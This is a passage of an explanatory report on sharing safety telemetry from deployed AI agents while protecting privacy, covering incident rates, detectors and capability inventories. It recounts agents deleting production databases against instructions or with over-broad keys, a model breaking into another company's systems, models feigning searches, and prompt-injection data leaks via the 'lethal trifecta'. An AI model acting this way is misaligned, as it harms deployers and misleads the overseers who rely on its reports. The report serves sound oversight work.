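# Privacy-Preserving Safety Telemetry from Deployed AI Agents

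## What is safety telemetry from AI agents, and why is it hard to share?

Safety telemetry from AI agents is data about failures, near misses and permissions that deployed agents send automatically and regularly. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Software development is by far the largest use to date. It made up nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls analyzed in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models.

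A vendor is the company that supplies the model or agent product. A deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own work and holds the resulting prompts, code and logs. Deployers hold most of the evidence of how agents fail, but it is mixed with material they have good reason to keep private. Whether they could share a useful part of that evidence without exposing the rest depends partly on technology and partly on who would trust whom.

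### One session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a developer asks it to delete some old build files. The program around the model sends the model that request along with standing instructions, a list of the tools it may call, the folders it may write to, and the name of the current folder. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, in this case a shell command that deletes files. The program runs the command, adds the output to what it sent before, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

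Each request therefore contains the conversation so far, including the contents of files the agent has opened, until the conversation grows too long and the program condenses it. A single request late in a session can contain most of the session.

The contents of the log depend on the product and its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export a record of every step to a log server of the deployer's choice, and Anthropic documents the fields. The developer's prompt produces an entry with the time, a session identifier and the prompt's length, but with the text blanked out. Each call to the model produces an entry with the model's name, the amount of text in and out, the cost and the duration. When the model generates a tool call, another entry records the kind of tool, whether the call went ahead, and whether a person, a script or a standing setting decided that. When the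 tool finishes, a final entry records whether it succeeded, how long it ran and the size of its output. The log includes the command itself only if the deployer turns on another setting.

Now suppose the command deleted a neighboring shared folder along with the build files. The default entries would show that a standing setting approved the shell tool and that the call took a few milliseconds and ended in "success". They would be the same if the agent had deleted only the build files, because "success" means that the command ran. Claude Code used to write a separate safety entry for cases such as refused actions, but Anthropic has withdrawn it. The remaining entries show that a call was blocked, but not always which check blocked it.

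Even a deployer with complete logs may not know that it has had a failure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while still appearing to complete the work. This test result is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. However, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, also concluded that users cannot reliably recognise what a tool call has done to their files. In 42% of those reports, the harm was outside the project the agent was working on, and developers are least likely to look there.

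### Who sees what

The deployer can see more of an agent's activity than anyone else. For example, Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's machine for 30 days by default, in addition to any data it exports, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

The agent vendor receives much less. Claude Code, for example, sends its vendor error reports and operational data on speed, reliability and usage, with no code or file paths in the operational data. Most of this reporting is off by default when the deployer accesses the model through a cloud provider. The vendor receives a full transcript only when a user chooses to send one.

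The model vendor is often a different company from the agent vendor. Every prompt and response passes through the model vendor's servers, and some are stored there. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless the customer has an exemption such as zero data retention, a promise not to keep them after processing the request. But the model vendor sees requests one at a time, so it may hold a lot of text about an incident without knowing that one occurred. Anthropic has no reliable way to join the requests it receives from other companies' agents into sessions, and could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place.

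"Cloud host" can mean the service that runs the model or the one that runs the deployer's databases and servers. Amazon's Bedrock is an example of the first kind. For some recent models, it requires customers to let Amazon keep prompts for up to 30 days and have its staff review them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the model vendor does not receive the prompts. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported complaints about an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic see such data. When an agent deletes something from the deployer's databases or servers, the second kind of host sees a valid key and a valid command.

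If the deployer runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate, the model vendor sees nothing. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain. A regulator sees only what someone reports to it or to the press.

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). By the founder's account, as Techzine relayed it, the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a credentials problem, and used an access key that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave access to much of the company's infrastructure.

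| Party | In this case | What such a party normally sees | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | PocketOS | Prompts, files, commands, the damage | Its own keys and backups |
| Agent vendor | Cursor | Anything from usage figures to transcripts, depending on the product | Approval steps, limits on commands |
| Model vendor | Anthropic | Separate requests and replies, for a limited time | The model's behaviour |
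| Cloud host | Railway | A valid key and a delete command | How much each key can do, delays before deletion |
| Regulator | Whoever has jurisdiction | Press coverage and filed reports | Rules for all of the above |

The deployer could tighten its own keys, but it could do nothing for the next company to run the same agent against the same host. The companies that could help that next customer each started with a fragment of the evidence, and they learned the rest because the founder spoke publicly. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against explicit instructions. Fortune (2025) could likewise report it because the user, Jason Lemkin, had described the experiment in social media posts. Nobody knows how many deployers in the same position said nothing, but Matias and Zhang provide at least one hint.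 They recount that after an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed.

### Why deployers cannot just send the logs

A coding agent reads source code, which for many firms is the main trade secret. It also reads test data and support tickets that contain customers' details, which privacy law restricts the firm from sharing, and configuration files that hold passwords and access keys. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and a log that copied a secret to a third party would leak it again. If the firm's lawyers use the agent or are investigating something it did, the agent's logs may also fall under legal privilege, which keeps confidential exchanges between lawyer and client out of evidence.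 In many jurisdictions, a firm that shares privileged material with an outsider risks losing that protection.

Removing names protects privacy less than one would hope, because names also appear in unexpected places. In Bolin's published example, the path of the working folder contains the user name, and the agent routinely sends that path to the model. Automatic redaction catches only the patterns that someone anticipated. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript, the software removes keys and tokens in known formats but uploads the source code unchanged. That code can identify its owner even if it contains no personal names. For example, a competitor could recognize the owner from a database table named after an unreleased product.

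Another approach replaces sensitive values with hashes, short codes that can't be directly reversed to recover the original. Cline, another coding agent, hashes file paths and commands. But a plain hash always gives the same code for the same input, so anyone who can guess the input can check the guess, and file paths and common commands are quite easy to guess. For this reason, Anthropic leaves the hash of a deployer's security settings out of its exported logs by default.

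A worse difficulty, which better redaction would not remove, is that investigators need largely the same data that a deployer would want to withhold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to explain why an agent failed, including the user's prompts, outside text that the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and its actions. As a compromise, it proposes putting redacted logs in the incident report and having developers and deployers keep the full logs for investigators who ask. That seems sensible for a serious incident that somebody has already noticed, but it does little for incidents that nobody has linked to one another.

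### Reports, counts and near misses

An event report is an account of one event, usually written by someone who noticed it. Aggregate telemetry consists of counts and lists that software sends on a schedule, including from sessions in which nothing went wrong. Event reports can explain what caused an event, but they are poor at showing how common that cause is because they don't include the total number of sessions.

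*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), the best recent collection of reports, catalogues 199 incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, 67 of them involving coding agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in 2026. Agents may have become more prone to accidents, people may have used them far more, or victims may have become more willing to report incidents, and the catalogue cannot show how much each contributed. Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in the wild. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and the rest came from vendors' own tests and from reports on attack campaigns.

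Counting incidents and near misses also requires defining them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, calls an event an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to an incident. A wider definition works better for telemetry because harm may be discovered late or never. Under this definition, an incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or breaks the agent's set limits. A near miss is an event that would have been an incident if a person, a safeguard or luck had not stopped it.

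Some events are hard to classify as either security incidents or near misses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without any approval step and could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted whole tables there. Both tables were scratch copies that the developer meant to rebuild, so the company found the actions authorised and harmless and, correctly by its own criteria, did not class them as security incidents. They are hard to call near misses too, since the developer was content to lose the tables. But nothing in the set-up could have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before an agent deleted it. Even a careful count of events would have missed the danger created by the agents' permissions.

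### What might leave the building

Three kinds of data are candidates for sharing:

- **Incident rates.** An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of use, such as sessions or actions. It could show that a new version of an agent deletes files more often than the old one, without anybody learning which files.
- **Capability inventories.** A capability inventory is a structured list of the tools, permissions and degree of autonomy that deployed agents have. It could have shown the exposed production databases in the case above before either agent issued a command.
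- **Finding fingerprints.** A finding is one detected fault or unsafe behaviour in an agent or its configuration, and its fingerprint is a short code computed from it. Two companies whose codes match can tell that they have the same fault without exchanging the details.

Designs for collecting such data borrow from older practices. In software crash reporting, a failing program sends its maker a technical trace, and the maker groups matching traces so that thousands of crashes become one bug with a count. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published statistics change little whether or not any one contributor takes part. Designers achieve it by adding calibrated random noise. In aviation incident reporting, pilots and airlines report errors to a body they trust in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment.

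In a hypothetical example, 10,000 organisations run the same coding agent for a total of 3 million sessions in one month. In each of 12 of these organisations, the agent once deletes files it had no authority to touch.

That is four incidents per million sessions, or one in 250,000. At that rate, an average organisation, with 300 sessions a month, would wait about 69 years for its first incident. The 9,988 organisations without one have no reason to think anything is wrong. Each of the other 12 has a single strange event, which it may put down to a badly worded prompt, and no way to learn about the other 11. The vendor could recognise a fault in its product if it saw all 12 events together. The example also takes the 12 incidents as known. In practice, each organisation would first have to notice that its files were gone and trace the loss to a log entry marked "success".

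## How could an incident rate for AI agents be measured?

An incident rate for AI agents is the number of incidents divided by a measure of use, and people have to choose how to define both. Those choices can change which of two products has the higher rate. Incidents are also so rare that a detector that is almost always right can still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### What counts as an incident

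In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers on the subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports the findings. "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear definition, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor and that incident counts depended heavily on news coverage.

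A definition such as "the agent caused harm or broke the limits set for it" helps, but someone still has to decide which events fit. A program can check some limits, such as a rule against writing outside the project folder, but not whether the developer wanted a particular table deleted, as with the scratch tables in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*. A check on permissions alone would have passed the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent's key allowed it. The user, the deployer's security team, the vendor and an AI model with written instructions could each count different numbers of incidents in the same logs.

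An incident count depends heavily on who judges what qualifies, as OpenAI's referrals to the police show. These referrals concern what people tell ChatGPT, not what agents do, but the counting problem is the same. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff review it in context, and the company notifies law enforcement if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The criteria are deliberately flexible. OpenAI disclosed in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* (October 30, 2026) that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter.

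OpenAI's referral count has no denominator. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company's post did not give the number of users or conversations behind the figure, or a total for any earlier quarter. If the next quarter's figure were 400, the cause could be an increase in dangerous users, growth in users overall, a more sensitive flagging system or more cautious reviewers. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not said which figures the reports will include.

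The number of reports can also differ from the number of incidents. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But several reports can concern the same user or the same image, as OpenAI explained in its figures for early 2025. Similarly, if an agent deletes 40 folders in one session, that could be counted as one incident or 40. Counting at most one incident per session is probably the simplest rule, and it prevents a single session from dominating the statistics.

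A useful incident count also has to distinguish a stray temporary file from a 30-hour outage. A rough scale might have three grades: the agent broke a limit but did no damage, it did damage that the deployer could undo, or it did permanent damage or exposed data to outsiders. The grade depends on the deployer as well as the agent, because a delete command that a firm with tested backups could undo would do permanent damage at a firm without them. A vendor comparing two versions of its agent would do better to grade the action, such as deleting production data, while an insurer would care more about the damage.

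Near misses should be counted separately from incidents. If a deployer installed a new check that blocked 50 bad commands a month and counted those as incidents, it would appear more dangerous even though the check had made it safer.

### Sessions, actions, hours or tasks

Suppose two agents each ran 10 million sessions last quarter. Agent A does small jobs in six-minute sessions of 20 actions each, and users typically need five sessions to finish a task. Agent B works alone for two hours per session, takes 200 actions and finishes one task. Agent A caused 40 incidents and Agent B caused 120.

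| Incidents per million | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 12 | A |
| Actions | 0.2 | 0.06 | B |
| Hours of autonomous work | 40 | 6 | B |
| Finished tasks | 20 | 12 | B |

Agent A has a third as many incidents per session as Agent B, but Agent B has less than a third as many per action, so either vendor could truthfully advertise the lower incident rate.

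Sessions are easy to count, but they are getting longer. An incident rate per session would rise as agents took on longer jobs, even if incidents became no more likely at any single step. Persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused internal access to one long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

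Incidents per action would be convenient to measure because coding agents already log every tool call. However, reading a file would count as much as dropping a database, and an agent that needlessly read every file twice would lower its rate. Counting only actions that delete, change or send something would remove much of that problem. Incidents per hour would account for how long an agent works without supervision, but faster chips would raise the rate, because an agent that did the same work with the same mistakes in half the time would have twice as many incidents per hour. Incidents per task would come closest to what a deployer wants to know, which is the risk of having an agent do a piece of work. But someone has to decide where a task begins and whether the agent finished it, and that usually means reading the prompts.

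The choice of denominator also depends on who is counting. A model vendor that sees only separate requests could calculate a rate per action but not per session. The deployer can easily count sessions, actions and hours. Sending all three counts would be sensible, since they are only totals and each corrects for a weakness in the others.

### How much a small count can show

In the earlier example, agents at 10,000 organisations caused 12 incidents in 3 million sessions, or 4 per million. Even if nobody missed an incident, the underlying rate may not be exactly 4 per million, because chance alone could produce 9 incidents in one month and 15 in the next. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

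The usual 95% interval contains the long-run averages that are consistent with a count of 12. If the average were 6.2 a month, a count of 12 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 21.0, a count of 12 or fewer would be just as rare. Dividing both averages by 3 million sessions gives an interval of about 2.1 to 7.0 incidents per million sessions. Any noise added for privacy would widen the interval.

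The interval assumes that the incidents are independent, which is a strong assumption. If one faulty update caused all 12 incidents, they are closer to one event than to 12, and the interval is much too narrow.

With an interval this wide, a vendor could miss changes that matter to it. If a new version of the agent doubled the rate from 4 to 8 per million, the vendor would need about 6 million sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting those sessions would take all 10,000 organisations together four months.

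Near misses could be measured more precisely than incidents because there should be more of them. If they were 30 times as common, the same month would produce 360 near misses, and the interval would be 108 to 133 per million, or about 10% either way. They would help track incidents only if the two rise and fall together, which somebody would have to check.

Most deployers will see no incidents at all, but they can still estimate an upper limit on the rate using the rule of three. After *n* sessions without an incident, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. This is because, if each session has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. An average organisation in the example, with 300 clean sessions in a month, can therefore rule out only rates above 1 in 100, which is 2,500 times the actual rate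 of 4 per million. To rule out rates above 4 per million, it would need 750,000 clean sessions, or about 208 years of use.

Zero counts cause problems when analysts compare rates as ratios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, handles them by adding half an event, so that *K* events in *N* samples give a smoothed rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). This does little harm in a sample of several hundred thousand. But for a deployer with 300 sessions and no incidents, it gives a rate of 1 in 602, about 400 times the true rate in the example. An average of thousands of such figures would also be far too high. Deployers should therefore send raw counts, in this case 0 and 300, so that the rate can be calculated from the combined totals.

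### What an automatic detector does to the rate

Nobody can read 3 million sessions, so a program or an AI model would have to search them. This detector's recall is the share of true incidents that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Suppose its recall is 90% and it raises one false alarm per 10,000 sessions. It would catch about 11 of the 12 incidents and raise about 300 false alarms. That is 104 flags per million sessions, 26 times the true incident rate.

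If both error rates are known, there is a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, the observed rate is 0.01036%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.01% leaves 0.00036%, and dividing by 0.8999 gives the true rate of 0.0004%, or 4 per million.

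However, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the corrected count a lot. Suppose the analyst uses 0.010% but the detector's real rate is 0.011%. That difference of 0.001 percentage points adds 30 false alarms, and the corrected count goes from 12 to about 45. If the real rate is 0.009%, the corrected count is minus 21. To measure the rate that precisely, people would have to confirm nearly 4 million sessions as harmless, which is more than the whole month's data. Even if the rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected count would run from below zero to about 50, because the number of false alarms also varies by chance.

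Published AI statistics often don't include measurement uncertainty. Rao and colleagues quote an anonymous participant in the NIST workshops who described recording it as "underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

A better approach is to have people check the flags. Each organisation would have few to check, since 311 flags a month across 10,000 organisations is about one per organisation every 32 months. The deployer can already see the session, so its own staff could check the flag and share only the verdict. Checking removes the false alarms, and dividing the 11 confirmed incidents by the detector's recall of 90% corrects for the missed ones, giving about 12. The deployer could estimate recall by staging incidents in a test environment and counting how many the detector flags, though staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

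NIST (2026) lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. For incidents this rare, automatic detection followed by human confirmation is the better choice, because people would otherwise have to review many sessions to find each incident. Human confirmation still has weaknesses. Users often cannot tell what a tool call did to their files, and a company that puts less effort into looking for incidents will report fewer of them.

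Under this arrangement, a deployer's monthly record could be short, with only the versions of the agent and the detector, the numbers of sessions, actions and hours, the number of flags, and the number of confirmed incidents in each grade. None of those fields contains prompts or code. Getting thousands of companies to fill in the fields consistently is harder. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that metrics are calculated differently for different uses of AI, and that this prevents anyone from building common monitoring tools.

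### Rates from real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published misbehaviour rates with a stated denominator and detection method, which is rare. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT-5 model with written grading instructions checked the last reply of each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates are per 100,000 replies.

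Per 100,000 replies, the graders found 63.4 cases of harassment, 4.6 of extremist content and 3.7 involving self-harm for GPT-5.4, and 267.7 cases of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2. The category closest to agent misbehaviour is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The graders found 35.2 cases of this per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4.

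The extremism grader flagged only about one in a million replies from the original GPT-5. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so it can hardly have raised more than one false alarm per million replies. That rate is 100 times lower than the rate for the detector in the example above, although a low flag rate can also mean that the grader missed cases. This suggests that automatic counting could work for narrow, well-defined kinds of misbehaviour. Agents are harder to measure because every graded step in a session can produce a false alarm. At one false alarm per million steps, sessions with 200 graded steps would produce one per 5,000 sessions.

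Counting incidents in real use can reveal changes that tests miss. None of the models produced extremist content in response to OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, but in real use the rate of such content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Rates from different months are hard to compare. For the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's life than between models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A vendor that wants to know whether a new agent is safer should therefore run the old and new versions in the same weeks on similar work.

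Changing the detector can also invalidate a comparison. After OpenAI revised its graders, the researchers had to recompute GPT-5's results on the difficult prompts to make them comparable with later models' results, which was possible because they still had the material. A telemetry system that keeps only counts could not regrade old sessions, so it would have to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while. Simple mistakes are also hard for outsiders to catch. The researchers first recorded the rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 because of a transcription error, which nobody could have detected from the published number alone.

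OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was mainly an attempt to predict these rates before release by replaying old conversations with a new model. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, however, the prediction was 1.7 per 100,000, which was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Replay is useful as an early warning, but errors of that size mean it can't replace counting incidents after release.

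Neither method can measure very rare failures at this scale. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occurred more often than about 29 times per million replies. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring behaviour by replay at 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. The agents in the example cause 4 incidents per million sessions, and their rate per message would be even lower because a session contains many messages.

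OpenAI has also studied coding agents by replaying roughly 120,000 of its own employees' sessions. A second AI model imitated the files, commands and network services that the agent would have used, so that the replay could not damage live systems. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at close to the same rates in the replays as in real use, and the method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. A sample of this size is useful for measuring common faults but too small for rare ones. By the rule of three, if 120,000 sessions contained no incidents of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as 25 per million.

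OpenAI publishes individual cases of serious misbehaviour. In September 2026, it released six reports covering the previous six months, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers topics including new ways for models to act without authorisation or coordinate with one another, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Like other event reports, these have no denominator, and further repeats of a known fault would not merit a new report.

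Outside researchers have even less data. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the estimates were usually within a factor of three of the real rates. They have not shown that public data would work as well for agents, whose behaviour depends on files and tools that a chat transcript does not contain. Their rates for ChatGPT leave out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API that other companies use to build products. Those services are where organisations are most likely to run agents on private code and data.

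## What would a capability inventory record, and what would it give away?

A capability inventory lists what deployed agents can do, so it can reveal a danger before anything has gone wrong, unlike an incident rate. It also describes how a company works and where it is vulnerable, so deployers have reason to be careful with it.

### What one record would contain

One of the 10,000 organisations in the earlier example might keep this record of its coding agent:

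| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and model | Coding agent 4.2, model version of 14 October 2026 |
| Tools connected | Shell, file editor, issue tracker, database server 1.8 |
| Can read | Project folder, shared build folder, issue tracker, test database |
| Can write | Project folder, shared build folder, test database |
| Network access | The company's code host and two public package sites |
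| Spending authority | Up to $40 a day on rented computers |
| Approval required | For database changes, but not for shell commands |
| Longest unattended run | 2 hours 10 minutes in November |
| Use | 300 sessions in November |

Before any file is lost, the record shows that this agent can delete files in a shared folder without asking anyone. NIST's list of ways to classify agent tools suggests another useful field, whether the agent's actions are reversible.

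Recording that an agent has a shell is less informative than recording its user account's permissions, because the agent can run any program that the account can run. An agent may also be able to do more than its settings suggest. An inventory compiled from the settings of PocketOS's agent would probably have listed only the test environment, and a person filling in the record might well have entered the access key's intended purpose instead of everything the key gave access to. To record the actual permissions, a program would have to query the cloud host about what each key within the agent's reach can do.

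### Where the data could come from

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, is the most common way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, declares each one's name, description and inputs. It may add four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a tool has no hints, agents should assume the riskiest answer for each. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warned in March that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files.

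Many servers leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined the declarations of 98,291 tools on servers they could reach through the official MCP registry and found no hints on 26% of them. One publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, supplied 45% of the sample. Among other publishers' tools, 47% had no hints. In another sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints or similar annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

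Tool declarations can't supply the approvals field either, because the program that runs the agent usually determines whether a person is asked for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source programs and toolkits for running agents have no approval step by default.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is already in wide use. When its latest version came out in July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Under the new version, a request sent to a tool server over the web carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway could count the calls to each tool without reading their contents.

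Configuration files on developers' machines are another source. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, reads these files to find agents and their tool servers even when they aren't running. It misses servers that a developer has set up inside a single project's folder.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives common names to fields such as the agent's version, the model it requested and the model that answered. Records leave out prompts and messages unless the deployer opts in, which is a good default for telemetry. But a record of activity shows only the tools an agent used, and an inventory also needs the ones it could have used. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved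 to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21. Model Context Protocol (MCP) has nevertheless deprecated its own logging feature and recommends the wider OpenTelemetry standard instead.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. After researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, in December 2021, many companies spent weeks working out which of their systems contained it. A bill of materials makes that a simple search. An AI bill of materials also lists models and the datasets used to train them. The formats for these bills are more settled than the agent conventions. SPDX became an international standard in 2021 and added fields for AI in 2024. Its main rival, CycloneDX, added similar fields in 2023. Both formats work well for the first two rows of the sample record, but they describe a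 product as its maker ships it, so two companies could have identical bills of materials even if only one let the agent write to its production database.

The deployer would have to supply the rest. Its cloud accounts contain the spending limits, and its logs show how long an agent ran between human inputs. An organisation that runs its own agent on an open-weight model may have all this data and report it to no one.

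### What public listings show

The UK government's AI Security Institute has made the largest public survey of agent tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). A search of GitHub and Smithery, an MCP registry, found 73,338 candidate servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped remove entries that were not working servers or did not clearly describe their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

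The same model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that act by changing something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human validators agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Tools that act made up 36% of those published.

Tools that act made up a much larger share of use. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two public software libraries and found that these tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Most of the growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that could make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

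The trend is probably real, given its size, but downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with one tool that reads and one that deletes added equally to both groups, even if agents only used it to read. A company that installs the same server on a new machine every day could add to the count each time, while a company that uses a remotely hosted server might never be counted.

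Public listings also leave out the tools that companies build for themselves, which may be the ones connected to payroll or production systems. Download counts don't show which permissions a deployer granted or whether anyone approves the tool calls. They could help fill in only one of the sample record's nine fields, the tools connected.

Vendors' publications don't fill many of these gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. When the researchers asked developers for corrections, only four of the 30 developers' entries drew substantive comments. More disclosure would help people compare products, but it would not show how customers use them, because the degree of autonomy can vary a lot within a single product.

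### What an inventory would be good for

Suppose researchers discover that version 1.8 of the database server in the sample record sometimes deletes tables when an agent asks only to read them. Inventories might show the agent vendor that 1,400 of the 10,000 organisations have connected that version and that 300 of those let agents call it without approval, which would help the vendor judge how urgent the problem was. Without inventories, the vendor would not know whether the flaw affected ten customers or most of them.

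Inventories would also supply better denominators for incident rates. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the agent could write outside its project folder in 600,000 of the 3 million sessions, and 10 of the 12 incidents happened in those sessions.

| Sessions | Incidents | Number of sessions | Incidents per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could write outside the project folder | 10 | 600,000 | 16.7 | 8 to 31 |
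| Could not | 2 | 2,400,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 3 |

The overall rate of 4 per million obscures a twentyfold difference, which is clear even with so few incidents. That difference would give a deployer good reason to check whether its agents need the wider permission. It would not prove that the permission caused the extra incidents, since organisations that grant it may also give their agents longer or messier jobs.

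Regulators could use the same breakdowns. Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on the computing power used to train a model can't account for agents, and that better criteria would include autonomy, tool use and the setting an agent works in. Somebody would have to collect data on these before a regulator could apply them.

Some risks depend on a combination of tools. The Model Context Protocol blog discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email and trick the agent into leaking the data. Separate totals for each kind of tool would not show how many agents have all three, so an inventory has to record which tools occur together. These combinations are also the information most likely to identify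 a company.

### What it would leak

Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 organisations connect their agents to a payments tool, 2% to a hospital records system, and 1% let agents run unattended overnight. If these choices are independent, the expected number of organisations with all three is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.1. An organisation with all three is therefore probably the only one. Anyone who knew those three facts, perhaps from a job advert and a conference talk, could pick out its unnamed record and read everything else in it, such as the spending limit and the missing approvals.

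Rare combinations appear even in very coarse data. The four MCP hints can each be true, false or missing, which allows 81 combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 in use, but the three most common covered 76% of the tools and the other 63 shared the remaining 24%. A single unusual tool can also greatly narrow down who might be using it. For example, Stein found a financial trading server whose downloads came mainly from Cyprus. Tools that a company builds for itself can reveal even more, because their names may include the name of the company or of an unannounced project.

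The permissions in a set of inventories would interest an attacker because they would show which companies let an agent change production systems without approval, and therefore where one hidden instruction could do the most damage. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already lists discovering an agent's configuration as a technique. A database with the full records of 10,000 organisations would save an attacker from doing this one company at a time.

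### Coarser categories and minimum group sizes

A deployer can make its record less revealing before sending it. "Database server 1.8" could become "database tool, can write", $40 a day could become "under $100", and a run of 2 hours 10 minutes could become "1 to 4 hours". To count agents with the lethal trifecta, the deployer's own software could check each agent and send only a yes or no.

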